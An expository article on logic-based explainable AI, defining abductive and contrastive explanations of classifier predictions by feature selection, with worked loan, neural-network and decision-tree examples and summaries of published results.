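# Abductive and contrastive explanations: logic-based definitions of explanation by feature selection

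## Background: classifiers, instances and explanations that select features

A classifier is a program that takes a description of something and assigns it to one of a fixed number of classes. A bank's classifier, for instance, reads a loan application and returns "grant" or "refuse". Many classifiers are too complicated for the people who rely on them to understand, and explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to give reasons for their outputs. One simple kind of reason is a short list of features. For example, a loan might be granted because of the applicant's credit score, and no change to the rest of the form would alter that decision. Logic-based (or formal) explainability is the part of XAI that defines exactly when such a list is correct. Its two central notions are the abductive explanation, a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, and the contrastive explanation,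 a minimal set of features whose change can alter it.

### The loan classifier and the notation

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, describe a loan classifier small enough to check by hand. The bank grants a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or holds more than 50,000 in the bank. Their applicant is 30, is borrowing for education, has a credit score of 750 and holds 60,000. The rule only checks whether each number is above its threshold, so we can replace the applicant's details with yes/no answers without changing the decision: Age (over 20?), Purpose (education?), Credit (above 700?) and Bank (above 50,000?). The bank then grants the loan if Age and Purpose are both yes, or Credit is yes, or Bank is yes. The applicant has yes on all four and gets the loan.

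Each entry on the form is a feature. The domain of a feature is the set of values it can take, which may be two answers, a list of categories or a range of numbers. An input consists of one value from each domain, and the feature space is the set of all possible inputs. Four yes/no features give 16 inputs. The loan classifier classifies three of them as refused (no to Credit, no to Bank, and no to at least one of Age and Purpose) and the other thirteen as granted. An instance is an input together with the class that the classifier assigns to it.

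In symbols, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

| Symbol | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| N = {1, …, m} | the set of features | 1 = Age, 2 = Purpose, 3 = Credit, 4 = Bank |
| Dᵢ | the domain of feature i | {0, 1} for each feature |
| F = D₁ × … × Dₘ | the feature space | 16 inputs |
| K | the set of classes | 1 = grant, 0 = refuse |
| κ: F → K | the classifier | κ(x) = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄ |
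| (v, c), with c = κ(v) | the instance | v = (1, 1, 1, 1), c = 1 |
| x_S = v_S | input x agrees with v on every feature in the set S | for S = {1}: the eight inputs with yes on Age |

The standard definitions also require that κ is not constant, meaning that at least two inputs get different classes.

Nothing in the table depends on how the classifier was built. κ is a function from inputs to classes, so two programs that compute the same function have the same explanations. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) illustrates this with a small neural network that takes two yes/no inputs, computes max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0), and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. Of the four possible inputs, only (0, 0) gives 0, so the network computes the same function as the formula x₁ ∨ x₂.

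Probabilistic classifiers also fit this framework. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, use a university admissions model that computes a probability of admission from four yes/no features and admits applicants at 0.50 or above. They call the resulting yes/no function the classifier's decision function. This function discards the probability, so applicants at 0.2933 and 0.0002 both get a "no", and a logical explanation explains that "no" regardless of how near the probability was to the threshold. For models that output a number, Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, proposes treating two outputs as the same when they differ by at most a chosen amount δ, so that the definitions for classes also apply to these models.

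### Selecting features and scoring them

Explanations of a single prediction mostly come in two forms. Explanation by feature selection returns a subset of the features in N. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, read this subset as the answer to a "Why?" question, meaning that if these features take these values, then the classifier makes this prediction. Explanation by feature attribution returns a number for every feature, meant to express its relative importance. For the loan applicant, selection would give something like "Age and Credit" (not necessarily a good explanation), and attribution would give four numbers.

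The most popular tools for both forms of explanation are heuristic. Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, selects features by searching for a set that, once fixed to the instance's values, makes the same prediction highly likely when the other features are drawn from some probability distribution. LIME, an earlier tool by the same researchers, attributes a score to each feature. It samples inputs close to the instance, fits a simple, usually linear, model to the classifier's predictions on them, and uses the coefficients as scores. SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, also attributes scores. It treats the features as players in a cooperative game and divides the credit for the prediction among them using Shapley values, a rule from 1950s game theory.

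These tools are model-agnostic, meaning they work from the classifier's outputs and ignore its internals. That convenience is a large part of why people use them, but ignoring the internals also limits what the tools can establish. Thirty yes/no features give more than a billion possible inputs, and a tool that queries a few thousand of them leaves the rest unchecked. Biradar and colleagues trace the main complaints against LIME and SHAP to this reliance on a small fraction of the possible inputs.

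A selected set is easier than a list of scores to turn into a statement that is true or false, namely that the chosen values force the prediction. A score of 0.3 for Credit can't be read this way until someone defines what the number measures, and for SHAP that choice has proved contentious. However, scores are easier to take in at a glance, and readers can't tell from a single set what role the features outside it play. Much recent work therefore tries to derive scores from sets.

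### The logic behind the definitions

The claim "every applicant over 20 gets the loan" is a "for all" claim, written with the symbol ∀. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and the applicant with yes on Age and no on everything else is one. The claim "some applicant over 20 gets refused" is a "there exists" claim, written with the symbol ∃, and the same applicant is enough to prove it. Each claim is the negation of the other. In general, "all inputs have the property" is false exactly when "there exists an input without it" is true. Abductive explanations are defined with a ∀ and contrastive explanations with an ∃, which is why the two are closely related.

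A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true. One formula entails another if every assignment that makes the first true also makes the second true. So entailment holds exactly when the conjunction of the first formula and the negation of the second is unsatisfiable.

This equivalence lets a solver prove a claim about a billion inputs without listing them. The solver takes the classifier written as constraints, the feature values to hold fixed, and the requirement that the class differ from c. Any input that satisfies all of these is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the fixed values guarantee the prediction. Researchers call a solver in this role an oracle. SAT solvers handle formulas over true/false variables, SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers add theories such as arithmetic, and MILP (mixed integer linear programming)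 solvers handle linear inequalities over integers and real numbers.

Some older vocabulary comes from the study of Boolean functions. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a term is a conjunction of literals. A term that entails a formula is an implicant of the formula, and it is a prime implicant if removing any literal breaks the entailment. For the formula x₁ ∨ x₂, the term x₁ ∧ x₂ is an implicant but not a prime one, because x₁ alone entails the formula. Prime implicants are defined for the formula as a whole, so to explain one instance, one considers only those that are true of that instance. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) states this more formally.

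"Minimal" has two meanings that people mix up. Suppose a door opens with either one master key or two ordinary keys used together. The sets {master} and {first key, second key} are both subset-minimal, because removing any key from either set leaves the door shut. Only {master} is smallest, meaning it has the fewest members. The definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations require only subset-minimality. Informal descriptions are often looser. Shih and colleagues introduce their explanations with the phrase "smallest subset of features", but their formal definition requires only that no proper subset also qualifies, and they note that one decision can have explanations of different lengths.

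### From faulty circuits to classifiers

Prime implicants were in use long before they were applied to machine learning. Electrical engineers used them to simplify circuits, and reliability analysts used them to find the smallest combinations of events that could bring a system down, according to *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021). The earlier use that led most directly to explanations of classifiers was the diagnosis of broken devices.

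Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, starts from a logical description of how a device behaves when its components work and an observation of what it did. One of his examples is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. On the inputs 1, 0 and 1 it should return sum 0 and carry 1, but the observed circuit returns sum 1 and carry 0. The description and the observation together contradict the assumption that all five gates work. A diagnosis is a subset-minimal set of components for which dropping the assumption that they work removes the contradiction. The adder has three diagnoses. The first is one of the exclusive-or gates alone. The other two each contain the other exclusive-or gate, paired with the or gate in one and with one of the and gates in the other.

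Reiter also defined a conflict set as a set of components that cannot all be working given the observation. He proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A minimal hitting set is a subset-minimal set that shares at least one component with every conflict set. De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990), in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, restated the result in terms of prime implicants.

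Reiter's theorem for devices applies almost unchanged to classifiers. The assumption "this gate works" becomes "this feature keeps its value", and the surprising observation becomes the false supposition that the classifier gave a different class. As with devices, this produces a contradiction, because fixing every feature at its value in v forces the class c. One can then ask which features are responsible for the contradiction.

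Two groups arrived at the modern definition from different starting points. Shih and colleagues started from Bayesian networks. They compile a classifier into an ordered decision diagram, a graph that tests one feature after another and ends in "yes" or "no". From the diagram they compute the prime implicants that match the instance, which they call prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. The method's weak point is the compilation, which is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, the simplest family they treat, and the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features.

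In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) encode the classifier as a set of constraints instead of compiling it, and use an oracle to check entailment. The same procedure therefore works on any model that can be encoded this way. They tested it on neural networks, with MILP and SMT solvers as oracles. The name comes from abduction, reasoning that looks for hypotheses that are consistent with a background theory and, together with it, entail an observed fact. Here the theory is the encoded classifier, the available hypotheses are the instance's feature values, and the observed fact is the prediction.

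Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, describes the two proposals as independent and their definitions as equivalent. Biradar and colleagues call the later one a generalisation of the earlier. These descriptions differ little, because the 2018 definition addressed classifiers with two classes, the 2019 one covered arbitrary classifiers, and both pick out the same sets where both apply. "PI-explanation", "sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation" (AXp for short) are therefore terms for the same thing, and the last has become the most common. Some researchers have questioned whether the link to abduction is genuine. Marques-Silva replies by directly constructing the abduction problem whose subset-minimal solutions are the AXps, and the construction looks sound.

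The set-up has hardly changed since. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) and *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) both begin with a feature space, a classifier and an instance, with only small differences in notation.

### What rigour means

In this field, a "rigorous" explanation is a claim that has been proved about the classifier for every input in the stated feature space. If a set of features guarantees that the bank grants the loan, then the bank grants it for every input in F that agrees with the applicant on those features, however rarely such inputs appear in the bank's records. People sometimes call these explanations local because each starts from one instance, but that word suggests that they are valid only near the instance. Marques-Silva prefers "localized" for an explanation that is computed for a single instance and holds across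 the whole space.

The proof is only about κ. It doesn't show whether the bank's rule is fair, or whether people with good credit scores repay their loans. It also depends on the choice of F. If F contains every combination of feature values, some of its inputs may describe nobody, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. A guarantee over F has to hold for those inputs too, so it may be stronger than a user needs, and this sometimes makes the explanation longer.

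A proof over all of F also requires a logical description of the classifier. Létoffé and colleagues call explanations based on such a description model-aware. They distinguish these from explanations that apply the same definitions to a sample of the classifier's behaviour. There, "every input" means only those in the sample, and the classifier may behave in any way on other inputs.

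## Abductive explanations: feature values that guarantee a prediction

Suppose we hold some of the loan applicant's answers fixed and let the others vary in every possible way. If the bank grants the loan every time, the fixed answers are sufficient for the decision. Formally, a set of features X ⊆ N is a weak abductive explanation of the instance (v, c) if

∀x ∈ F: x_X = v_X → κ(x) = κ(v)

In words, every input that agrees with v on the features in X gets the same class as v. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a weak abductive explanation with no proper subset that is also one. A single counterexample rules out a set. For example, {Age} fails because of the applicant who is over 20 and has the value "no" for every other feature.

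An AXp is a set of features, but its guarantee depends on the values those features have in v. The set {Credit} explains this applicant's loan only because the credit score is good. Some researchers therefore write the explanation as a partial instance, such as "Credit = yes", which carries the same information as the set of features together with v. *ExplAIner* (2026), which proposes a query language for explaining classifiers, uses this notation.

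### Adding features keeps the guarantee

If X is a weak abductive explanation, so is every larger set X′ that contains X. To prove this, take any input x that agrees with v on X′. Then x also agrees with v on X, and since X is sufficient, κ(x) = κ(v). X′ is therefore sufficient too. Researchers call this property monotonicity. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) uses the same step for inputs in which some features have no value.

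Every prediction has at least one AXp. The full feature set N is always a weak abductive explanation, because only v agrees with v on every feature. Removing features from N until no more can be removed without losing the guarantee leaves an AXp. The empty set is never a weak abductive explanation, because κ is not constant.

Monotonicity also makes minimality easy to check. A set of 30 features has more than a billion proper subsets, but we only need to test the 30 that leave out one feature each. If any proper subset were sufficient, at least one of those 30 would contain it and so also be sufficient. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), most algorithms for finding an AXp rely on this version of the definition.

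### Working through the examples

The four loan features have 16 subsets. Twelve of them contain Credit or Bank, and a yes on either guarantees approval. The other four are ∅, {Age}, {Purpose} and {Age, Purpose}, and only the last is sufficient. So 13 of the 16 subsets are weak abductive explanations, and three of those are minimal: {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}.

{Age, Purpose} is an AXp even though it has two features and the other two AXps have one each. *ExplAIner* has a separate query for the minimum abductive explanation, the smallest sufficient set, which for this applicant would return {Credit} or {Bank}. A bank that reported only minimum explanations would not tell this applicant that age and purpose were also enough.

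Refusals need longer explanations under this rule because the fixed answers must rule out every way of getting a loan. An applicant with yes on Age and no on the other three has a single AXp, {Purpose, Credit, Bank}. An applicant with no on all four has two AXps, {Age, Credit, Bank} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}.

The definition works the same way for numerical features. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, describe a small neural network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4. Its hidden layer computes

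h₁ = max(2x₁ + x₃, 0) and h₂ = max(x₂ − x₁ − x₃, 0)

and the network's output rule amounts to choosing class c₁ when h₁ ≥ 4h₂ and class c₂ otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the class is c₁. The set {x₁, x₃} is an AXp. With x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, h₂ is max(x₂ − 4, 0), which is zero for every allowed x₂. Neither value is enough alone, since (1, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 3) both get class c₂. The other two pairs of features turn out to be AXps as well.

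This example also shows that sufficiency depends on the feature space. If x₂ could go up to 6, the input (1, 6, 3) would give h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 2 with the same network weights. The class would then be c₂, so {x₁, x₃} would no longer be sufficient.

### Prime implicants and sufficient reasons

Each set X of features corresponds to a term, the conjunction of the conditions xᵢ = vᵢ for the features i in X. X is a weak abductive explanation exactly when this term is an implicant of κ(x) = c, and removing a feature from X removes the corresponding literal from the term. So the AXps of an instance are the prime implicants of κ(x) = c that are true of that instance.

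The loan formula (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄ is the disjunction of its three prime implicants. All three are true of the applicant with four yeses, so each one gives an AXp. For an applicant with yes only on Age and Purpose, only x₁ ∧ x₂ is true, so {Age, Purpose} is the only AXp. To explain a refusal, we use the prime implicants of the negated formula.

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* gives an example of two inputs in the same class that share no explanation. The function returns 1 exactly when its two yes/no features agree, so its prime implicants are x₁ ∧ x₂ and ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂. Only x₁ ∧ x₂ explains the input (1, 1), and only ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ explains (0, 0).

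Darwiche and Hirth introduced the name "sufficient reason" for these terms in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) and defined the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons. For an applicant with yes on everything except Bank, the complete reason is (Age ∧ Purpose) ∨ Credit. The complete reason is unique up to logical equivalence, and they proved that its prime implicants are exactly the sufficient reasons, so one formula represents all the AXps of an instance. Two people can get the same decision for different complete reasons, as when one classifier in the paper admits two students, Greg and Susan.

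### The link to abduction, and the dispute over it

Marques-Silva makes the link between AXps and abduction exact by building an abduction problem from a classifier with yes/no features and two classes. He adds a variable hᵢ for each feature, true exactly when xᵢ = vᵢ, and a variable o, true exactly when κ(x) = κ(v). The table lists the parts of the problem. The manifestation is the observed fact to explain.

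| Part of the abduction problem | For a classifier | For the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Background theory R | the encoded classifier, with the definitions of h₁, …, hₘ and o | the bank's rule |
| Hypotheses H | h₁, …, hₘ | "Age is yes", "Purpose is yes", "Credit is yes", "Bank is yes" |
| Manifestation | o | the bank grants the loan |

A solution is then a set X ⊆ H such that R together with X is consistent and entails o. The consistency condition always holds, because the instance v makes all the hypotheses true at once. The remaining condition, entailment, defines a weak abductive explanation, so the subset-minimal solutions are exactly the AXps.

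In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) objected to the name "abductive explanation". They argued that abduction in general isn't restricted to sample points, whereas an AXp can only fix features at the values of one particular input. Kolárik and colleagues repeat the complaint that people often misuse the term. They allow a solution to be any formula about the inputs that guarantees the class, and they call such a formula a space explanation. An example for their small network is x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. This formula covers a prism, while the AXp {x₁, x₃} covers only a line segment inside it, where x₁ = 1, x₃ = 3 and x₂ runs from 0 to 4.

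Marques-Silva is right that the name "abductive explanation" fits. In the definition of abduction he uses, whoever poses the problem chooses the hypotheses. Ignatiev and colleagues considered two choices in their original 2019 paper. If the hypotheses include every yes/no feature and its negation, the solutions explain the class in general, and the consistency requirement is needed to rule out solutions like "Credit is yes and Credit is no". If the hypotheses are just the values of one instance, the solutions are AXps. Restricting attention to one instance is therefore a choice of hypotheses, and the result is still abduction. Kolárik and colleagues nearly concede this by defining AXps as a special case of their own general notion.

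His reply doesn't address the more interesting half of the objection, that these hypotheses may be too narrow. In one of Ignatiev and colleagues' examples, a classifier takes two integers and returns 1 if at least one is positive. For the input (3, 2), the AXps are "the first integer is 3" and "the second integer is 2", though any positive value of either integer would guarantee the same prediction. Explanations that state ranges of values handle this example, and general formulas can also express relationships between features.

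More general formulas tend to be harder to read. In Labbaf and colleagues' tests on a heart-attack classifier with 13 features, AXps had 8.1 conditions on average, while a typical space explanation had 51 inequalities. Exhaustive simplification reduced one variety of space explanation to 3.8 inequalities, but it took about 17 seconds per input instead of 0.04 and timed out on their two other networks.

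The ∀ in the definition of an AXp ranges over all of F, including inputs that nobody has recorded. Kolárik and colleagues are therefore mistaken, at least for AXps computed from an encoded classifier, when they object that the early methods leave the classifier's behaviour unknown outside the dataset or samples generated from the model.

The dispute over the word does not affect the correctness of any AXp or the algorithms for finding one. The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) discusses the same explanations under the heading "Implicants". In practice, users have to decide how much generality they want in exchange for a longer or more complicated statement.

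### One instance, and a rule for the whole space

An AXp of one instance also explains every other input that has the same values for the features in the AXp. If X is an AXp of v, and another input v′ agrees with v on X, then v′ has the same class as v. X is also an AXp of v′, because the tests for sufficiency and minimality use only the values of the features in X, which are the same in both inputs. The loan applicant's explanation {Credit} is therefore a rule, "if Credit is yes, grant the loan", that holds for all eight inputs with a good credit score. The other explanations of these inputs may differ. For example, {Bank} is an AXp for the original applicant but not for an applicant with yes on Credit alone.

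The rule describes only κ. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* says that the definition "reflects the model's computed function". Every prediction has an AXp, including every wrong one, so a short explanation is not evidence that the classifier's prediction is correct.

In the definition, "fixing Credit and letting Bank vary" means going through the rows of the feature space, so the explanation {Credit} isn't a causal claim about people's lives. In life, someone who empties their savings account may well damage their credit score at the same time. {Credit} also doesn't show that the good score was needed for this loan, because the applicant's bank balance would still get them the loan without it.

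### When two outputs count as the same

A model that predicts a house price will rarely return exactly the same number for two different houses, so requiring equal outputs would make most explanations very long. Létoffé and colleagues turn Marques-Silva's tolerance δ into a similarity predicate σ(x), which is true when x and v count as having the same output. For a regression model π, which returns a number, they use

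σ(x) := |π(x) − π(v)| ≤ δ

For a classifier, σ(x) is still κ(x) = κ(v). A weak abductive explanation is then a set X with

∀x ∈ F: x_X = v_X → σ(x)

The proof of monotonicity carries over, because it never depends on what stands to the right of the arrow.

The choice of δ can change the explanation. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with two yes/no features that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1, 3/2 on (0, 1), and −1/2 on (0, 0). The output to be explained is 1, on the instance (1, 1). With δ = 0, the only AXp is {x₁}. With δ = 1/2, {x₂} is also an AXp, because fixing x₂ = 1 leaves only the outputs 1 and 3/2. With δ = 3/2, every output counts as similar, so the only AXp is the empty set. The theory doesn't determine the right value. In one worked example, Marques-Silva chooses δ = 1/2 and remarks that this keeps the computation straightforward. That is a fair reason in a tutorial, but not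 for a model that a bank uses.

A solver can treat the tolerance δ as two separate limits, one on how far the output can rise and one on how far it can fall. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) does this for models whose output is a sum of component functions. For each component, the method computes the largest rise and the largest fall that the unfixed features allow. A set of features is sufficient if the rises and the falls each add up to at most δ.

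*The Explanation Game* (2025) also relaxes equality on the input side, replacing xᵢ = vᵢ with xᵢ ≈ vᵢ, where the user defines closeness. A looser match on the inputs makes sufficiency harder to achieve, unlike a larger δ, because the guarantee has to cover more inputs. For example, the applicant's original bank balance is 60,000. If "close" means within 5,000, {Bank} still guarantees the loan. If it means within 15,000, a balance of 45,000 also counts as a match, and {Bank} no longer guarantees the loan.

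### Guaranteeing confidence as well as the class

Even when only the class matters, an AXp can cover inputs on which the model is much less confident than on the one being explained. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, study this in gradient-boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees to get a score S(x). The class is +1 if the score is zero or more and −1 otherwise. The sigmoid function converts the score into a confidence between 0 and 1, which may differ from how often the model is right.

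In their small iris example, the AXp "petal width = 1.9" guarantees the class Setosa, but the score is either −5 or −3, depending on petal length. The model is about 99.3% confident in the first case and 95.3% in the second. Chagas and colleagues call the worst score among all covered inputs the minimum confidence threshold of the explanation, so here it is −3. They then let the user demand a better worst case. For an instance of class +1, a set X has to satisfy

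∀x ∈ F: x_X = v_X → S(x) ≥ τ

for a chosen τ. Setting τ = 0 gives back the ordinary condition. τ can't be higher than S(v), because v is itself one of the covered inputs. For class −1 the inequality is reversed. Monotonicity holds here too, so removing features one at a time still finds a minimal set.

Chagas and colleagues call the results "confidence-aware abductive explanations", but in the standard terminology some are only weak abductive explanations, because they are minimal for the confidence condition and may contain features that the class alone doesn't require. In one example from Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, the confidence-aware explanation has eight features. Seven of them form the ordinary AXp, and the eighth, marital status, is included only to raise the confidence.

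They trained models on four datasets and explained 100 randomly chosen inputs from each class. The averages for class +1 show how weak the ordinary guarantee is. The last two columns require every covered input to have at least 75% of the explained input's score:

| Dataset (number of features) | Confidence on the explained input | Confidence guaranteed by an AXp | Features in the AXp | Confidence guaranteed at 75% | Features at 75% |
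|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.52 | 0.81 | 5.29 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.86 | 0.84 | 6.69 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.30 | 0.99 | 8.03 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.25 | 0.89 | 19.12 |

On Spambase, a dataset for detecting junk email, the model's average confidence in the explained predictions was 92%, but the AXps guaranteed only 52% confidence. This is expected because the procedure for finding an AXp keeps removing features as long as the remaining ones still guarantee the predicted class, so it tends to stop close to the decision boundary.

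Chagas and colleagues describe the increase in length as modest because, on Spambase, it is about 10% of all 57 features. A reader would notice that the explanation itself had grown by 44%, and on Mushroom it more than doubled. They also looked for smaller improvements by searching for any explanation with a strictly better worst case. For between 1% and 34% of inputs, depending on the dataset and class, they found one with no extra features. The better explanation often used different features, so they recommend computing it from scratch instead of adding features to an existing AXp.

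## Contrastive explanations: features whose change can alter a prediction

From an abductive explanation, the loan applicant learns which answers were enough to get the loan. Someone the bank has refused usually has a different question, namely which answers would have had to be different. To answer it, we reverse the earlier test. We let a chosen set of features vary, hold all the others at their values in the instance, and look for an input that gets a different class. A set of features Y ⊆ N is a weak contrastive explanation of the instance (v, c) if

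∃x ∈ F: x_(N∖Y) = v_(N∖Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

An input x that meets both conditions is a witness for Y. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a weak contrastive explanation with no proper subset that is also a weak contrastive explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues introduced the definition in an equivalent form in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (2020), where the instance's values for the features outside Y do not guarantee the class on their own. So Y is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when these other features, N∖Y, are not a weak abductive explanation.

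If Y has the property, so does any larger set containing Y, because the same witness still meets both conditions. The full set N has the property because κ is not constant, so every prediction has at least one CXp. The empty set does not, because only v itself agrees with v on every feature.

### Working through the loans

The applicant with yes on all four features is refused the loan only if Credit (a good credit score) and Bank (savings) both change to no, along with at least one of Age and Purpose. The CXps are therefore {Age, Credit, Bank} and {Purpose, Credit, Bank}, and the only other weak contrastive explanation is the full set.

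Refusals are easier to overturn. An applicant with yes on Age and no on the other three features has three single-feature CXps: {Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}. An applicant with no on all four has the CXps {Credit}, {Bank} and {Age, Purpose}.

In practice, CXps tend to be short. Ignatiev and colleagues tested ensembles of decision trees on six datasets and computed every explanation of each instance they tested. Depending on the dataset, CXps averaged between 1.4 and 3.6 features, and AXps between 1.9 and 7.5. The researchers suggest that people may prefer CXps because they are shorter. However, short CXps also mean that changing only a few features can overturn these models' predictions.

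### When a change is certain to work

Every feature in a CXp has to change. If a witness kept one of them at its old value, the others would already be a weak contrastive explanation, so the set would not be minimal. If all the features in a CXp are yes/no features, each can change in only one way, so changing all of them is certain to alter the prediction.

Changing every feature in a weak contrastive explanation may not change the prediction. For example, take the function that returns 1 exactly when its two yes/no features agree, with the instance (1, 1). The set {1, 2} is a weak contrastive explanation, but changing both features gives (0, 0), which has the same class.

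When features have more than two values, changing every feature in a contrastive explanation (CXp) doesn't always change the prediction. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) describes a college that rejects an applicant with an SAT score below 1450, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. Grade average and essay together form a CXp. If the applicant passes the essay, the decision changes with a high grade average but not with a low one. The CXp identifies the features to change but not their new values, so an applicant who sees only the CXp may well change the right features in the wrong direction. A witness supplies one set of values that changes the prediction, and a solver that proves that a set of features is a weak contrastive explanation normally produces a witness in the process.

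### Why this class rather than that one

The name "contrastive" comes from a view of explanation associated with the philosopher Peter Lipton and, more recently, the computer scientist Tim Miller. Ignatiev and colleagues quote Miller's version, that people ask "why event P happened instead of some event Q". In the definition of a CXp, P is the predicted class and Q is any other class. With two classes, Q can only be the one alternative, but with three or more, changing the features in a CXp may produce a class that nobody asked about.

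*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a bank that can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline. An applicant approved for a small loan wants to know why they didn't get a large one. An ordinary CXp might name features whose change would get the application declined, which doesn't answer the question. To require a specific alternative prediction q, we replace κ(x) ≠ κ(v) in the definition with κ(x) = q. Ignatiev and colleagues call the minimal sets of features whose change can produce q targeted contrastive explanations.

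Darwiche and Ji illustrate the difference with a small decision tree with two yes/no features and three classes. Their instance is in class c₂. Changing the first feature moves it to c₁, and changing the second moves it to c₃. Both {1} and {2} are CXps, but only {2} explains why the class is c₂ rather than c₃.

There are two ways to compute a targeted CXp. Ignatiev and colleagues start with every feature free to vary, so that some input has class q. They then fix the features one at a time at their values in v, keeping each one fixed if class q is still possible. The features that remain free form the explanation. Darwiche instead merges the classes other than q. If we treat "small loan" and "decline" as a single class, the only other class is "large loan", so an ordinary CXp of the merged classifier is a targeted CXp of the original one. Merging is more useful in theory, because every result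 about ordinary CXps then applies to the merged classifier. One such result is the hitting-set theorem that links CXps to AXps, which Ignatiev and colleagues state only for untargeted CXps.

A targeted CXp is always a weak contrastive explanation in the ordinary sense, but it may not be minimal, because changing only some of its features may be enough to change the prediction to a class other than the target.

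### Witnesses as adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the classifier's prediction changes. A witness for a CXp fits this description if we measure the alteration by the set of features that change. Ignatiev and colleagues connect the two through robustness, which one can define for an instance as the smallest number of features that must change to reach another class. The changed features in an input that achieves this minimum form a CXp of the smallest possible size.

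The features changed in a CXp's witness are only guaranteed to form a subset-minimal set, so another input might alter the prediction by changing fewer features. The definition also doesn't limit how far each value moves, so turning one pixel from black to white counts as a one-feature change even though anyone could see it. The word "adversarial" also usually implies that the classifier's new answer is wrong, which the definition of a CXp doesn't require. If our first applicant lost their credit score and their savings and then borrowed for something other than education, the refusal would be what the bank intended.

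Contrastive explanations (CXps) can expose the same kind of weakness as adversarial examples. Ignatiev and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes made by an image generator, reaching 80% accuracy on the test images. For each image they studied, they listed the first 2,000 CXps in order of size, and found many that consisted of a single pixel, often near the edge of the image. The generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, which real images rarely have. The classifier had learned to rely on them, so changing a single edge pixel was enough to change its prediction from "real" to "fake".

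They also compared these pixels with SHAP's highest-scoring pixels. On 100 random images, the pixels in the 100 smallest CXps included 40% of an equally long list of SHAP's top pixels. On a second task, telling 3s from 5s, the figure was 60%. Random choice would give about 8% and 5%, so the overlap is greater than chance. Part of it arises because the trees ignore many pixels, and both methods can only pick out pixels that the trees use.

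### Counterfactuals and the closest worlds

Some researchers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably, but Marques-Silva points out that the two can differ. A counterfactual explanation usually gives new values as well as features, and usually must be as close as possible to the instance. Under one definition that Darwiche and Ji discuss, it is an input from another class that differs from v on as few features as possible. When all features are yes/no, these inputs correspond one to one with the smallest CXps. For the applicant with no on all four features, they are the input with a good credit score and the input with enough savings. {Age, Purpose} is also a CXp, but it yields no counterfactual of this kind because it requires two changes. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) mentions other definitions of counterfactual explanations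 that include CXps as a special case.

Philosophers study counterfactuals as conditional sentences, such as "if the applicant had had a good credit score, the bank would have granted the loan". Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed an account on which such a sentence is true if, among the possible worlds where its first half is true, its second half holds in all those closest to the actual world. Liu and Lorini applied this account to classifiers in *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*. The worlds are inputs, the actual world is the instance, and the distance between two inputs is their Hamming distance, the number of features on which they differ.

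Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva compare this account with CXps in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. Their example is the classifier

κ(x) = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃

with the instance v = (1, 0, 0), which has class 0. The CXps are {2}, with the witness (1, 1, 0), and {3}, with the witness (1, 0, 1). The only other input that differs from v on one feature is (0, 0, 0), and it also has class 0.

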